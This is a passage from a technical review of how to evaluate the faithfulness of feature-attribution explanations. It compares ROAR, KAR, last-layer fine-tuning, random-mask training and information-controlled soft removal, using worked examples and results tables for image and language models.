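*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same objection, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the data set. Hama and colleagues add that ROAR measures the model's accuracy rather than any particular prediction, so its values aren't comparable with areas between ordinary curves. Brocki and Chung suspect this is why integrated gradients did worse than random under ROAR but better than random in their own tests.

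*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that a retrained network can also pick up cues from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong and colleagues later measured this information leak and tried to prevent it with ROAD.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues made 540 edited data sets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, or 120 runs, and left out ImageNet because of the compute required.

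### Negative scores that leak the answer

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific reason for ROAR's odd results in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. When ROAR removes pixels from the highest score down, it removes the pixels with negative scores last. These can be among the most informative pixels in the picture, and they become more informative as the others are removed.

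Suppose a data set has ten classes with 100 pictures each, and a wheel shape appears in 50 pictures of cars and 90 of trucks. The shape is better evidence for "truck", so an attribution may give it a negative score in the car pictures and a positive one in the truck pictures. ROAR deletes it from the trucks and leaves it in the cars. Before the edit, 36% of the pictures with the shape were of cars. Afterwards all of them are, and the retrained network can learn this.

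Pixels on the object itself can also get negative scores, even when they support the right class. Suppose a stroke raises the logit for "7" from 1 to 2 and the logit for "1" from −2 to 0, and no other class matters. The probability of "7" falls from 0.95 to 0.88, so an accurate attribution of the probability gives the stroke a negative score. With Cai and colleagues' handwritten digits, the pixels left at the end of a ROAR run sometimes showed a "1" that was part of a "7", or a "4" that was part of a "9".

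Hooker and colleagues' results partly support this diagnosis. When they squared the scores, which removes the signs, the basic methods became slightly better than random. The signs may therefore explain why those methods did worse than random, but not why VarGrad did so much better than all of them.

Cai and colleagues' remedy is to go back to KAR, which they call KEAR. The extended version of their paper (2025) gives the accuracies of retrained networks with 90% of the pixels removed:

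| Data and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, KAR (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, KAR | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| STL-10, KAR | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

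Every method is worse than random under ROAR and better than random under KAR, where integrated gradients is always first. Integrated gradients does less well when the two tests are considered together. On MNIST, its gap between KAR and ROAR is 2.0 points, compared with 8.0 for SmoothGrad, because the pixels it ranks lowest are nearly as useful to a new network as the ones it ranks highest.

Cai and colleagues treat the KAR order as correct because it matches theory, which they take to imply that integrated gradients should beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad should beat the plain gradient. This argument is partly circular, since a test is meant to check whether the theory holds for a given network. Integrated gradients also has an advantage here because the test replaces removed features with the same value that the method uses as its reference input.

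### Retraining only the last layer

To reduce computation and stay closer to the original model, Cai and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network. Their fastest version trains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training time, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

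They draw one curve that keeps the pixels with the highest signed scores and another that removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores, and report the area between them. This is close to delta-AUC, but it mixes the two sort orders that gave inconsistent results in the four-token example. On ImageNet, in percentage points:

| Attribution | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
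| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients performs very poorly on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The gradients may be almost flat along most of the path from the reference input to the picture, or the effects of interacting pixels may cancel. For example, consider the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The two inputs are equal all along the straight path, so both derivatives are zero there and integrated gradients gives each input a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which is consistent with the last row of the table.

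Both explanations are plausible, but Cai and colleagues didn't test them separately. They blamed the test when ROAR gave integrated gradients a surprisingly low score, but blamed the attribution when their own test did the same.

Freezing most of the network also has a drawback. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 13% accuracy, while Hooker and colleagues' fully retrained networks reached about 64%. The training set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a new last layer repairs only a small part of the disruption caused by removing pixels.

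### Preparing the model before the test

ROAR trains a new model for each attribution method and each level of removal. Brocki and Chung train one model on randomly edited pictures and use it for the whole test. For half of the training batches, they draw a rate of up to 30% per batch and black out that share of the pixels at random. In large photographs, each blacked-out pixel also has a 1% chance of growing into a black square up to ten pixels wide.

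Because the masks are random, their shapes contain no information about the class, so the network can't learn to classify from them, as it can in ROAR. The attributions also come from the network under test. Training with the masks slightly lowered accuracy on intact pictures, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet.

As on Food-101, the area between the curves for signed integrated gradients rose on ImageNet, from 15.9 to 61.8, and on CIFAR-10, from 14.0 to 59.6.

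The method with the largest area also changed. On the ordinary Food-101 network it was SmoothGrad-Squared, at 31.2. On the prepared network it was a signed version of SmoothGrad, at 69.4, while SmoothGrad-Squared scored 31.3. This fits Brocki and Chung's suspicion that the black pixels had hidden the effect of counter-evidence, but the extra training may also have changed which pixels the network uses.

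The preparation doesn't cover the whole curve either. With these settings, even the most heavily edited training pictures lose only about 40% of their pixels on average, while the curves continue to 100%. Brocki and Chung also caution that training with random masks prepares the model only for random damage. An attribution may pick out an unusually disruptive set of pixels that random masks would almost never produce.

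*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* goes further with text by fine-tuning the model on masked inputs. Half of each batch stays intact. Each text in the other half gets its own masking rate, from 0 to 100%, and the tokens to mask are chosen at random. The model therefore learns to classify texts at every point on the removal curve, including the end, where every token is masked. The best it can do there is predict how common each class is, which gives the fully masked input a sensible score.

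In the paper, RoBERTa models fine-tuned this way on 16 data sets lost no performance on intact texts. Fine-tuning on masked texts alone did reduce performance, so the intact half is needed to preserve it.

It also tests whether the masked texts are still in-distribution for the model. The procedure records the range of the network's activations on validation texts with random masks, then checks whether the activations for attribution-guided masks fall within it. A text that fails the check may be out of distribution. The paper acknowledges that passing doesn't prove a text is in-distribution, because a statistical test can't prove that there is no difference.

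Attribution methods that work by masking tokens, such as leave-one-out, became consistently more faithful on the prepared models and generally beat gradient methods. One would expect this if unfamiliar mask tokens had been distorting their scores. But these methods also use the same mask token as the test, which may explain part of their lead.

Both approaches explain a modified model. If a hospital already uses a classifier, a good result on a fine-tuned copy doesn't show that explanations of the original are faithful, because the copy may give the same features different weight. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* proposes using the fine-tuned model itself, which avoids this problem. That requires access to the training process, and the method has so far been shown only for masked language models, not for the kind that powers chatbots.

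One way to compare how well these schemes measure faithfulness is to test them on attributions whose correct order is already known. *F-Fidelity* (2024), which proposes another measure meant to withstand unfamiliar inputs, creates such a set by taking one attribution method and randomly damaging its scores by increasing amounts. It reports that its measure recovered the correct order better than existing ones on images, time series and text.

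This is a useful but easy check. It assumes the undamaged attribution was faithful, since adding noise to a bad ranking may not make it worse. Random damage is also very different from the errors that wrongly score well on removal tests, such as an edge detector's neat outlines.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Fine-tuning a large language model just to test its explanations is often impractical. Some researchers keep the model unchanged and change how they remove words. In soft removal, an attribution's scores, scaled to between 0 and 1, are the probabilities of keeping each word. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, and otherwise the experimenter sets its embedding to zero. Soft-NS (for sufficiency) measures how much of the model's original output remains. Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness) reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring words tend to be removed,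 and measures how much the output changes.

Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours attributions with high scores overall. Suppose one attribution gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.3. The first will usually get the better Soft-NS simply because the model receives more of the input.

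The effect was large on film reviews with Llama 3.1-8B. Value zeroing blanks out one token's internal representation at a time. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Attribution | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
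| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat all the established methods in the comparison because they kept many more words. Delta-AUC doesn't have this problem, since at each step it removes the same number of units for every ranking.

To correct it, Huang and Chan raise all of an attribution's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

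Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. For a target of 0.5, the second attribution above needs an $\alpha$ of 0.5, which turns its scores back into those of the first, so the two get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the areas under the resulting curves, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

The correction can fail for attributions with many zeros, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If half of the words have a score of exactly zero, the average can't get above 0.5, so the correction can't reach higher targets.

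These are the average results for Llama over five data sets. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The last column leaves out the BoolQ data set and is computed from the published scores.

| Attribution | π-Soft-NS | π-Soft-NC | π-Soft-NC without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.502 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.567 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.568 |
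| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.542 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.552 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.550 |

The correction moves random scores to last place on π-Soft-NS, as it should, but on π-Soft-NC they still beat attention and value zeroing. Huang and Chan conclude that Grad-ELLM is strongest on π-Soft-NC, but its lead comes entirely from BoolQ, where the scores are several times larger than elsewhere. On Mistral-7B, its lead over DeepLIFT was only 0.003. For each data set and model, they also tried five settings for the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines and kept the one that did best on these same measures.

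Soft removal doesn't make the inputs much more natural, either. Each random draw leaves a word intact or replaces it with a vector of zeros, so the model still processes texts full of blank positions. Huang and Chan concede that such inputs may differ from natural text. Their method also averages 15 draws for each target, so the two measures together take 570 model runs per evaluated token, while a pair of removal curves with 10% steps takes about 20.

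### The deployed model or familiar inputs

| Scheme | Which model it tests | Has the model learned from such inputs? | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delta-AUC | The deployed model | No | None |
| π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC | The deployed model | No | Hundreds of model runs per token |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | The deployed model with a new last layer | Only the last layer has | A short training run per method and level |
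| ROAR and KAR | A new model per method and level | Yes | Up to thousands of full training runs |
| Random removal during training | One altered model for all methods | Mostly | One training run |

None of these schemes tests an unaltered model on inputs of the kind it was trained on. ROAR and KAR are the furthest from the deployed model, and they suit the different question of which pixels or words a model could learn from. Random removal during training is the most attractive option for a developer who hasn't released a model yet, because the tested model can also be the one that people use.

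A developer can compute delta-AUC on a model already in use and on a copy fine-tuned with random masks, with fresh attributions for each. If the attribution methods rank the same on both, the ranking is less likely to be due to unfamiliar inputs. If the rankings differ, as they did for Brocki and Chung, the developer still can't tell whether the masks distorted the original model's outputs or the fine-tuning changed which features the model relies on.
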